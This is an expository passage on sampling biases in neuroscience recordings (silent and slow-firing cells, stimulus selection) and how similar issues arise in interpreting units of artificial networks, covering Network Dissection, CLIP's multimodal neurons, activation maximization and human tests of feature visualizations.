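Juxtacellular recording also uses a glass pipette, placed right beside a cell. Diamantaki, Frey and colleagues used it to record from the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, while rats explored an arena or a raised circular track (*Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration*, 2016). Of 190 recordings, 163 (86%) were from silent cells. The true share of silent cells was probably higher, because the experimenters often discarded contacts with them.

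In the examples that Diamantaki and colleagues show, the silent cells fired readily when injected with a small current, so they weren't dead. The researchers also reconstructed the branches of 13 cells, and a classifier that used only branch shape correctly labeled 11 of them as active or silent. This hints at a lasting difference between the two groups, although 13 is a very small sample. But each rat explored only one small environment during a recording, and a cell that was silent there might have fired somewhere else.

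The dentate gyrus seems to be an extreme case. In juxtacellular recordings from a region of mouse cortex that processes touch, only 14 of 106 cells fired less than once every 100 seconds. Levenstein and Okun use these data to argue that the dark matter problem is "a non-problem". They estimate that about 15% of cells in this kind of cortex are silent (firing less than once every 100 seconds), about 25% fire between that rate and once per second, and another 25% fire more than ten times per second. On their account, most of the missing cells do fire, but too slowly for sorting software to identify them.

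The 90% figure seems much too high for this part of the cortex. But a cell that fires slowly can be nearly as hard to study as a silent one. A cell that fires once every 100 seconds produces 18 spikes in a half-hour session, rarely enough to form a clear cluster, let alone show what the cell responds to.

### What a search selects

For decades, experimenters advanced a single metal electrode slowly through the brain until they found a cell that was firing well. This search favored cells with large spikes and high firing rates. Bruno Olshausen, one of the developers of the sparse coding model, illustrates the effect in lecture slides on the primary visual cortex, or V1. If firing rates across a population follow an exponential distribution with mean m, and the experimenter keeps only cells with rates above a threshold t, the sample contains a fraction e^(−t/m) of the population and has a mean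 rate of t + m. With a true mean of 1 spike per second and a threshold of 2, the experimenter keeps 14% of the cells and measures a mean of 3.

Experimenters also looked for cells that responded to their stimuli. Sun, Killian and Pezaris (2024), in *More than expected*, recorded from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the main relay between the eyes and the cortex, in three awake monkeys without searching for responsive cells. They could not map a receptive field for 75 of their 303 units, but most of these 75 still responded to the flickering patterns on the screen, at a lower and steadier rate than the others. An experimenter searching for cells with clear receptive fields would probably have missed them. However, each of these units came from a channel that also picked up a cell with a receptive field, so sorting errors could have attributed one cell's responses to another.

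Anesthesia can also change what an electrode finds. According to Hromádka and colleagues, cells in the auditory cortex of anesthetized animals mostly respond briefly to a sound. In their awake rats, some cells kept firing throughout the sound, some fired after it ended and others fell silent. Researchers can also detect some cells under anesthesia that are silent when the animal is awake. Hubel and Wiesel's cats and the monkey with Gross's hand cell were anesthetized, so some of the cells recorded in them might have behaved differently in an awake animal.

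### The chance of showing the right thing

A cell may go unnoticed even if the electrode is in the right place and the sorting is perfect, because the experimenter never shows it anything it responds to. If a cell responds to a share s of all things, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen stimuli excites it is

1 − (1 − s)^n

| Share of things that excite the cell | 100 stimuli | 1,000 stimuli | Stimuli needed for a 95% chance |
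|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 99% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | about 30,000 |

The top row is close to Waydo's estimate for the human medial temporal lobe. For the bottom row, showing 30,000 pictures six times each, for one second at a time, as in the experiment that found the Aniston cell, would take 50 hours without a break. That is about 100 times as long as a screening session. Choosing things the patient is likely to care about improves the odds, but only if the experimenters guess correctly what sort of thing the cells respond to.

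The table also shows how a small set of stimuli distorts the sample. Suppose half of the cells in a region respond to 0.5% of things and the other half to 0.01%. With 100 stimuli, about 97% of the cells that respond at all will come from the less selective half. The same experiment will also make the cells it finds look more selective than they are, as with the 100 pictures in the earlier example, and it will miss most of the cells that really are that selective.

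Experimenters can't show a neuron every possible image. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, considers images of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of gray. There are 2^384 such images, which is more than 10^100.

### How much of V1 was understood

In 2005, Olshausen and Field combined several of these problems into one estimate, that about 85% of V1's function was unexplained. In their slides, they estimated that experimenters had missed 5–10% of V1 cells because the cells' spikes were small, another 5–10% because they didn't respond to the stimuli, and 50–60% because they fired too slowly. Allowing for some overlap, they estimated that researchers had adequately sampled 40% of the cells, which they considered generous. For cells that researchers had studied, the best models explained 30–40% of the variation in responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the 40% sampled by the 30–40%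 explained gives 12–16% of V1's function explained.

The calculation is better read as a provocation than as a measurement. It assumes that nothing researchers learned from the sampled cells applies to the others, although many slow-firing cells may have ordinary preferences for edges. Some of the unexplained variation is also noise that no model could predict. When David and Gallant allowed for noise in 2005, their model accounted for about 40% of the variation that was predictable in principle. Even for the cells that electrodes did find, then, the standard description missed more than half of the predictable variation in their responses under natural conditions.

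### What newer tools have fixed

Silicon probes with hundreds of recording sites have mostly replaced single metal electrodes in animal research. Experimenters insert them without searching for active cells, which removes much of the old bias toward those cells. Several sites also pick up the same cell, which makes it easier to separate from its neighbors. The best-known design is Neuropixels. In 2017, its developers used two of these probes to record more than 700 well-isolated cells at once in an awake mouse. In 2025, the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between research groups, published recordings from 699 probe insertions in 139 mice. The sorting software found about 620,000 units, but only about 76,000 passed the collaboration's tests for a well-isolated cell.

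These probes still miss quiet cells. Levenstein and Okun cite an anatomical estimate that about twice as many neurons lie within range as the software isolates. In their comparison, the slower half of the cells fires 8.7% of all spikes in Neuropixels recordings from mouse visual cortex but only 4.1% in the juxtacellular recordings from the touch area, as expected if the probes miss some of the slowest cells. The missing cells probably contribute to the "hash", the spikes that the software detects but can't assign to a cell. If they fire like the slower half of the isolated cells, they would add about 17% to the isolated cells' spikes. The hash typically adds 20–50%, so it could easily include the missing cells' spikes.

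Calcium imaging avoids spike sorting. Researchers give neurons a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires, and film the neurons through a microscope. They can often see a cell's body even if it never fires, so they can count inactive cells too. In 2021, a group at Rockefeller University imaged about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, measuring each about twice per second. But calcium signals change slowly, and the indicators in common use don't reliably show single spikes. A cell that fires once a minute may therefore look silent, so calcium imaging hasn't settled how many cells are truly silent.

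Wiring maps provide a nearly complete list of the cells in a piece of brain, which recordings lack. The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, imaged the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched movies. The researchers then cut the tissue into thin slices and used electron microscopes to map about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections between them. They can therefore compare what a neuron responds to with the cells it connects to. However, the map covers one piece of one mouse's brain and includes many cells whose activity was not recorded. A complete map of a fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, includes about 140,000 neurons but no recordings of their activity.

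None of these tools increases the time an animal can spend looking at pictures. If a million cells each respond to 0.01% of pictures, a session with 1,000 random pictures will excite about 95,000 of them, a huge sample by the standards of earlier work. But about 95% of those cells will have responded to exactly one picture, which is too little to show what a cell prefers. Researchers could solve this by testing each unit on millions of inputs, but so far they can do that only in artificial networks.

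## Recording every unit of an artificial network

A researcher who runs a million pictures through an artificial network can expect about 100 responses from a unit that responds to only 0.01% of them. Hubel and Wiesel followed the same logic on a smaller scale when they used slits of light.

### What gets easier, and what doesn't

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, lists the advantages of studying artificial networks rather than brains. Researchers can record every unit on any number of inputs. There is no recording noise, the units don't tire, and researchers can return to exactly the same units to record anything they missed. Spike sorting is unnecessary because each number is already matched to the unit that produced it. A silent unit, which an electrode would miss, shows up as a row of zeros.

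Researchers also know the strength of every connection in an artificial network, which a wiring map of a brain doesn't directly give. They can also share the network so that others can examine the same units, whereas nobody will record from the Jennifer Aniston cell again. For example, anyone can download InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, and check Olah's statement that unit 447 in the layer called 4c detects cars.

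Most of the early studies of image networks had a further advantage because they used convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Researchers usually count all these copies as one unit with an activation at each position. A small team can therefore look at every unit in the early layers of InceptionV1. Olah estimates that these layers have about 1,000 distinct units, compared with some 150 million cells in the human primary visual cortex.

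People can still examine only so many units, though. In 2020, in a passage quoted in The Transmitter's *Trading places*, Olah and his colleagues proposed spending "thousands of hours tracing through every neuron and its connections". That is realistic for 1,000 units. But Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. At five minutes each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 19 years just to look at them, so researchers now often have language models write the descriptions. The choice of inputs also still matters. If a dataset contains no lamps, a lamp unit will appear inactive, or it will seem to prefer whatever looks most like a lamp.

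### Sampling a unit step by step

A careful study of a unit goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a large and varied dataset, and set part of it aside.
2. Run the rest through the network.
3. Store each unit's activation for each input. A million tokens of text give about 459 billion activations in Llama 3.1 8B, so it is often more practical to keep each unit's highest values and a random sample of the others.
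4. Collect the top-activating examples and some examples from every other range of activation, including negative values if the unit has them.
5. Propose a description that fits the whole sample.
6. Use the description to predict the unit's activation on the inputs set aside, and count both the misses and the false alarms.

The same steps work for a direction. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a unit is any single number that can be computed from the input, including a weighted combination of neurons.

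Many studies have looked only at the top-activating examples in step 4, which can miss what a unit usually responds to. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. One unit responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Goh and colleagues called it an East Africa unit, although the word that activated it most was "Ghana", which is in West Africa. They then labeled more than 400 images from across its activation range without seeing the activations, and found that at medium strength the unit responded mostly to people of African descent.

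Medium activations matter because they are much more common than high ones. Goh and colleagues note that high activations tend to become exponentially rarer as they increase. If all of a unit's activations follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the fraction above a level t is e^(−t/m). Among a million images, the top 100 would then be those with activations above about 9.2 times the mean. These 100 images would contribute only 0.1% of the unit's total activation, while about 117,000 images would have activations between two and four times the mean.

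Another unit in CLIP, which responds to Donald Trump, shows why step 6 is useful. Goh and colleagues labeled about 650 images across its range of activations. Among the images with the most negative activations, they noticed four related to Black or gay rights. Four could easily be a coincidence, so they took 20 new images from web searches without first checking the activations. These also produced activations roughly three to six standard deviations below zero.

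*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) gives three reasons why the field has largely moved past reading neurons directly: a neuron can mix several meanings, lists of neurons came without a stated threshold, and readings did not carry over from one study to the next. Better sampling can fix the missing thresholds but not the mixing of meanings.

### Small networks in the 1980s and 1990s

Researchers were interpreting hidden units long before networks were large. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. Given a person and a relationship, such as "aunt", the network had to name the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input didn't show which people were alike.

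Information about the person had to pass through a layer of six units. After training, one unit separated the English people from the Italians, another tracked the person's generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. Hinton could read a unit's response to all 24 people from its incoming weights, so no stimulus went untested. The code was distributed, since no unit stood for a single person, but several units had clear meanings, much like Földiák's units for "animal" and "striped".

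In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995), Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues examined hidden units across their whole range of activation. They trained a network to recognize the type of a logic problem and whether its argument was valid. For each hidden unit, they then plotted its activation on every training problem as a dot. The dots fell into separate bands, and the researchers could interpret almost all of the bands by looking at what the problems in each had in common.

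Their network used unusual units, which respond most when the weighted sum of their inputs is close to a particular value. Ordinary units may not produce such neat bands. Berkeley later argued that the bands made networks more like systems of explicit symbols than people expected. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* calls this conclusion premature. A band can have a clear meaning even if the network needs bands from several units to reach an answer.

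### Faces, cats and lamps

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether a network could develop a face-selective unit without labels identifying the pictures that contained faces. They cited the grandmother cell as their inspiration. Their network had a billion adjustable weights, and they trained it for three days on 1,000 machines, using one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Its training objective was derived from Olshausen and Field's.

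They then tested every unit as a face detector on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from other images.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% |
| Best of 100,000 simple filters | 74.0% |
| Best unit after training | 81.7% |
| Best unit after training without face pictures | 72.5% |

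The last row is a good control because it shows that the unit's selectivity depended on having faces in the training data. The best unit made about half as many errors as always answering "no face". The cat unit, which newspapers made famous, reached 74.8% on a test with the same proportion of cats, a little over a quarter fewer errors than always answering "no cat". More than a third of the images in these tests showed the target. In the videos, a standard face detector found faces in fewer than 3% of randomly chosen patches, so a response there would be much weaker evidence of a face.

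Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, 2014) found more specific units in a convolutional network they had trained on 2.4 million photographs of scenes. The labels named the type of scene, such as "bedroom", but not the objects in it.

They ran about 200,000 images through the network and took the 60 that activated each unit most. To find which part of an image a unit responded to, they covered a small patch at about 5,000 positions and measured how the activation changed. In the last convolutional layer, each unit depended on a region about 72 pixels wide on average, although its connections covered a region 195 pixels wide.

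Paid online workers named the common theme of the 60 cropped images for each unit and marked the images that didn't fit. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fit at least three-quarters of their images. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 141 detected objects, including 15 for buildings and six for different kinds of lamp. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54).

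"Responds most strongly to lamps" is a safer description of a unit than "detects lamps", because the workers judged only the top 60 images, 0.03% of the total. If 10,000 of the images contained lamps, a unit could get a perfect score from 60 of them and not respond to the rest. Zhou and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem by testing units on fully labeled scenes, where many of them picked out their objects well. But *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several measures of selectivity and found that even the most selective units missed many examples of their object, responded to many other things, or both.

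### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers' descriptions with a formula, using images in which people had labeled the pixels belonging to objects, parts, materials and other concepts. The method has three steps:

1. For each unit, find the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, and mark those positions.
2. For each of 1,197 concepts, count the pixels that are both marked and labeled with the concept, and divide by the number that are either marked or labeled.
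3. If the highest of these scores is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If a unit's marked area is as large as the area labeled "lamp", the unit passes even when only about 8% of its marked pixels are lamps. But if lamps cover 0.5% of all pixels, that is still about 15 times the share expected by chance. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the networks' ranking.

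They also asked people whether the automatic labels described each unit's top image patches. In the last convolutional layer of a scene network, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer the figures were lower, at 37% and 82%, mainly because the dataset had too few labels for simple colors and textures. Even when a label matches a unit well, people can disagree about it. For one unit, the formula's label was "crosswalk" and a person's was "horizontal lines". Calling a frog's convexity detector a "bug detector" raises the same problem.

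### Are single units better than random directions?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that researchers studying image networks, like neuroscientists before them, first found selective units and then turned to populations. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues raised doubts about units early, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They collected the images that most activated single units, then did the same for random directions by finding the images x with the highest v·φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of activations for x and v is a list of random weights. In a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, the images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as the images for units. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

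This would be a serious problem for interpreting units, since it suggests that their apparent meanings come from the method. However, Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and looked only at the top ones. Photographs of dogs tend to produce similar activations across a layer, so if one scores highly in a random direction, many others will too. The top ten images could all show dogs even if the next thousand had nothing in common.

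Bau and colleagues tested the idea with their formula. They randomly rotated the axes defined by the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained on scenes, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the test and found a significant drop in both networks it covered.

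The rotation also partly addresses the concern about the lenient threshold. The rotated units had the same 1,197 chances to match a concept but matched far fewer concepts than the original units did. The measure counts distinct concepts, though, so some of the drop could have come from several rotated units matching the same common concept. The rotation also doesn't show that units are the best directions. Klindt and colleagues found learned combinations that were easier to interpret than single units, so the units in these networks seem to be better than random directions but not as good as carefully chosen ones.

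### Why training might favor the unit axes

A network can work without being interpretable, so it is a little surprising that its units are any more interpretable than random directions. The usual explanation is that the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Klindt and colleagues also support this explanation with a more formal argument.

Suppose a layer needs to pass on two quantities, the evidence for a dog and the evidence for a car, neither of which can be negative. It could give each its own unit. Or it could turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that one unit gets the sum and the other gets dog minus car. Without a nonlinearity, the two designs are equally good, as in Smolensky's linear network. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, they aren't:

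| Evidence (dog, car) | Separate units after ReLU | Mixed units before ReLU | Mixed units after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, −1 | 3, 0 |
| 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 3, −3 | 3, 0 |

The mixed units give the same output for both pictures, so later layers get no information about whether there was any evidence of a dog. If the network's task depends on that information, training favors units that line up with the two quantities.

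The network could also avoid the loss by adding a large constant to the second unit, so that it never went below zero, but then ReLU would have no effect. If there are more things to represent than units, they can't each have their own axis. So the argument explains why units might tend to be interpretable, but it doesn't predict how many will be.

Researchers who study language models look at MLP neurons partly because some steps in the MLP act on each neuron separately. In Llama, these steps are SiLU and the multiplication that follows it. No comparable step acts on the entries of the running state one at a time, so there is much less reason to expect individual entries to mean anything.

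### A unit for sentiment

A notable early result for text came from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). They trained a language model with a single layer of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. The model read one byte (roughly one letter) at a time and learned to predict the next. Its training data had no labels showing which reviews were favorable.

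To see what it had learned, they trained simple classifiers on its activations, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. As in sparse coding, this penalty favors using few units. On film reviews, the distribution of one unit's final activations had two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. A threshold on this unit's activation alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit's value while the model wrote reviews also changed their tone.

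Radford and colleagues suggest that the unit holds almost all of the model's information about sentiment. The two percentages don't quite establish this, because the other units could contain copies of the same information. A direct test would be to remove the sentiment unit and see how well a classifier does with the remaining 4,095. The result is still strong evidence that a single unit can track something abstract across its whole range. The sentiment unit's two poles are also opposites, unlike those of gated neurons, which are often unrelated.

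### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

Concept cells respond to both a thing and its name, but none of these units did. Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP that do. Their main example responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, real spiders, and pictures of the word "spider". They compared it with the Halle Berry cell and, for contrast, with a unit from InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. CLIP also has a unit for the television series *Friends* that responds to Jennifer Aniston.

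In a random sample of 50 units from the same layer, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* classifies 76% as interpretable, 18% as polysemantic and 6% as uninterpretable. Because the sample is small, the share of interpretable units in the whole layer could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The classification relied on the images and words that excited each unit most, and on images synthesized to excite it. A unit can pass this kind of test and still behave differently when it responds at medium strength, as the East Africa unit does.

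The comparison with concept cells fairly describes what the units respond to. Like the Aniston cell, they respond to related people, so the Trump unit also responds, though more weakly, to Mike Pence. But Goh and colleagues avoid the term "concept neurons" because it might encourage people to read too much into the units.

CLIP is trained to match pictures with words, so we should expect it to learn features that cover both. Sheridan Feucht makes this point in *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), course notes written with David Bau, but grants that it is surprising to find some of these features in single units. According to the notes, Gabriel Kreiman, who worked on the original study of the human cells, has since come to doubt that line of research. CLIP also treats words and things as more interchangeable than people do. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" repeatedly across a picture of a meerkat,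 the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5%.

CLIP represents most of the people it recognizes with combinations of units rather than a unit for each person. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports a similar result for San Francisco. CLIP can often identify a photograph as taken in the city, and sometimes even identify the neighborhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit. They also couldn't break the city down into units for things like "California" and "city". They had access to every unit and could run as many photographs as they liked, so missed cells and short sessions, which can limit brain recordings, don't explain the result. They suspect that the information lies along a direction, or in some more complicated pattern across many units.

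## Building the stimulus a unit prefers

Activation maximization builds an input that makes a unit respond strongly, whereas a search through a dataset can only find inputs that are already in it. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting pictures feature visualizations. Neuroscientists have adapted the method to look for the images that excite individual brain cells most.

### Following the gradient

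Let a(x) be a unit's activation for an image x. In the notation of *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), slightly simplified, the goal is to find

x* = argmax a(x)

which means the image with the highest activation. Nobody can check every image, so the method climbs in small steps:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Compute the gradient ∂a/∂x, which lists how quickly the activation would change as each pixel became brighter.
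3. Replace x with x + η ∂a/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
4. Repeat until the activation stops rising.

The gradient takes little computation in an artificial network. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust the weights during training, can also work out how to adjust the pixels. Gradient ascent may end at a local maximum, so different starting noise can lead to different images. Most of this work has been on images. Text is harder because a word can't change by a tiny amount.

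Without further constraints, the result often looks like noise. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by one brightness level out of 256 moves the activation up or down by 0.001. Changing them all in the direction that raises the activation increases it by about 150, whereas changing each in a random direction typically moves it by only about 0.4. A viewer would notice neither change. The climb can therefore reach a high activation through a huge number of tiny adjustments without producing anything recognizable. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) adds that extreme pixel values and fine repeating patterns can also produce high activations, and the basic procedure does nothing to discourage them.

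### Keeping the image natural

The usual remedy is to maximize a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural and λ sets its weight. A common penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighboring pixels. A row with brightnesses 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5, while 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has 1, so the penalty favors smooth areas with a few edges.

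Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximization in 2009, and most later work has gone into better constraints on the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi penalized local variation in 2015. Other groups blurred the image between steps, or shifted and rotated it slightly so that only patterns that survive such changes could build up. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues searched only among images that a second, generative network could produce. The version that became standard, from Olah and colleagues (2017), combined small random transformations with describing the image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, rescaled so that fine patterns no longer dominate the optimization.

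Every constraint adds assumptions about what images should look like. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, point out that with a generative network it is unclear how much of the picture comes from the unit and how much from the generator. Their own method adjusts the image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real images, rather than maximizing the unit's activation. People found the results easier to understand than those of older methods. But for a unit inside the network, the real images are patches that already activate it strongly, so the method loses some of the advantage that building an image had over searching a dataset.

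### Evolving images for monkey cells

An electrode measures how much a cell fires but not how the firing would change with each pixel, so there is no gradient to follow. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used trial and error instead. A generative network turned lists of 4,096 numbers into color images. Each experiment started with 40 random textures. In each round, the software showed a monkey the images and counted the cell's spikes. It then kept the ten most effective lists and made 30 new ones by recombining and randomly altering the previous lists, favoring the more effective ones. Each experiment ran for up to 250 rounds, or about 10,000 images, over one to three hours.

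Ponce and colleagues ran the experiment 46 times at recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex of six monkeys. Some sites were single cells and others were multi-units. In almost every run, the synthetic images evoked stronger responses over the rounds. They then compared the highest response to a synthetic image with the highest response to a natural one. The two differed significantly in 25 of the 46 runs, and the synthetic image evoked the higher response in 24 of those.

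The highest of thousands of noisy responses will tend to be high partly by luck, which could favor the synthetic images. When one cell was retested two days after the search, however, the later synthetic images still excited it more than 2,550 natural images did, with each image shown 10 to 12 times. The search had produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown patch with dark spots. Of the ten natural images that excited the cell most, five showed a monkey's head and torso. The resemblance is suggestive, but someone who saw only the synthetic picture might not have thought of a monkey.

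Some evolved images looked like faces, and one resembled an animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown. Others matched no obvious category. The evolved images also helped predict which photographs would excite a cell. When Ponce and colleagues used an image-recognition network to find photographs similar to a cell's evolved image, those photographs excited the cell more than dissimilar ones did.

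### A model in place of the cell

Another solution is to train an artificial network to imitate the cell, then follow the network's gradient. *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) did this for sites in area V4 of monkeys. The resulting images raised firing above the levels that natural images produced. They could also control several sites somewhat independently.

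In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and their colleagues applied the idea to the primary visual cortex of five mice. On the first day of an "inception loop", they used calcium imaging to record more than 2,000 cells per mouse while the mice viewed 5,100 photographs. Overnight, they trained a network to predict the responses, then used gradient ascent to synthesize the image predicted to excite each of 150 cells per mouse most. On later days, they showed the mice these images and recorded from the same cells.

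They compared each synthesized image with several alternatives. One was the cell's linear receptive field, the best stimulus according to a model that only takes a weighted sum of the pixels. Another was the best Gabor patch, a blurred patch of stripes like those that simple cells prefer in the textbook description. A third was the best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the same area as the synthesized image.

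| Alternative | Cells tested | Synthesized image stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best cropped photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |

The advantage over Gabor patches is the most striking result, because it means that textbook stripes and edges are not the best stimuli for most of these cells. The synthesized images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. The advantage over photographs is less certain, since about 60% of the cells showed no significant difference. The results come only from cells whose responses the models predicted fairly well, so they may not hold for other cells.

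### What can change without losing the response

A single best image shows what a cell is selective for but not its invariance. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, therefore synthesized 20 images per cell that differed from one another as much as possible, while keeping the model's predicted response to each at or above 85% of its response to the best image. This produced 20 nearly identical patches of stripes for simulated simple cells and, as expected, stripes shifted sideways for simulated complex cells.

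In 500 real cells from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, below the 85% target. As a control, Ding and colleagues altered the best image in random directions, keeping the results closer to it than the varied images were. These control images produced only 55% as much response as the varied images, so the cells tolerated particular kinds of change and not just any small change.

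Many cells had a receptive field in two parts. One part responded to almost any piece of a particular texture, so the texture could shift without much effect. The other part responded only to a fixed pattern in a fixed place. To test this description, the researchers built new images with random pieces of the texture in one part and the fixed pattern in the other. These were 86% as effective as the varied images. When the texture filled the whole receptive field, the figure dropped to 31%.

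This pattern could also appear if two cells were mistaken for one, so Ding and colleagues checked for it in Neuropixels recordings and found similar results. Units whose spike timing suggested merged cells were no more likely than other units to show the pattern.

The cells usually preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part, which suggests that they help to detect the borders of objects. When the researchers ran bird photographs through their models, the images that excited a cell most tended to have the bird's outline where the two parts met. This is evidence of what the cells respond to, but it doesn't show whether the mouse uses them to find borders.

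Such models also allow searches that would take too long to run on an animal. Ding and colleagues screened 41 million pieces of photographs, which would take more than a year to show at the pace of their experiments. Only 0.006% reached the 85% level.

### Do the pictures help people?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether feature visualizations, which are often beautiful, also help people understand units in InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. With Olah's synthetic images as references, they were right 82% of the time. With natural images, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost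 four seconds faster. Experts did no better than other participants.

In Zimmermann (2021), *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, synthetic images were about as helpful as other kinds of reference image in showing people which part of a picture matters to a unit. Participants had to predict how covering part of a photograph would change the unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with synthetic images and 60% with no reference images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar test of a newer method, MACO, with 174 people, in which accuracy did depend on the type of visualization. However, the units in that test came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a category that already has a name.

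Units in larger models were no easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-choice test on 767 units from nine models, collecting more than 130,000 responses. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million adjustable weights, and their training sets from about a million to 400 million images. Accuracy with natural images was about 80% for all of them, and none beat GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the oldest of the nine. Synthetic images were less helpful than natural ones for every model.

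These scores are probably too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which should give almost no information about what the unit responds to. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, presumably by using the weakly activating references to rule out an answer. Small differences between models in the earlier study are therefore hard to trust. The advantage of natural images is more reliable, because Borowski and colleagues also found it when they showed only one strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones, with 73% correct against 65%.

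Colin and colleagues designed a test without this shortcut, in which people click where they expect a feature to appear in a new image. They applied it to directions from sparse autoencoders rather than to single neurons. The four general-purpose models they tested all scored lower than a model of similar size trained only to classify labeled images. People were worst at locating features from DINOv2 but most confident in their descriptions of them.

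### Away from the peak

In the easy version of the two-choice test, the photographs came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder by choosing the more activating photograph from the 99th percentile, where it still activated the unit more than 99% of images did. Accuracy fell sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Seeing what activates a unit most therefore helps people recognize other images at that extreme, but they learn little about even the rest of the unit's top few percent.

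Like CLIP's East Africa unit, an imaginary unit might respond most strongly to one thing and more weakly to another, with an activation of 10 for violins, 7 for trucks and 0 for everything else. If one in every 1,000 photographs shows a violin and 20 show a truck, trucks cause 95% of its responses. But optimizing an image for the highest activation will produce a violin. Starting from different noise or optimizing for varied images won't help much if every image has to have an activation near the peak.

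Real cells can be at least this mixed. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes visual cells that respond strongly to images with little in common, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge for a single cell. Walker and Sinz also found that their synthesized images were poor templates for predicting a cell's responses. Predictions based on how well each photograph matched the cell's best image were worse than those from its linear receptive field, even though the best image excited the cell more.

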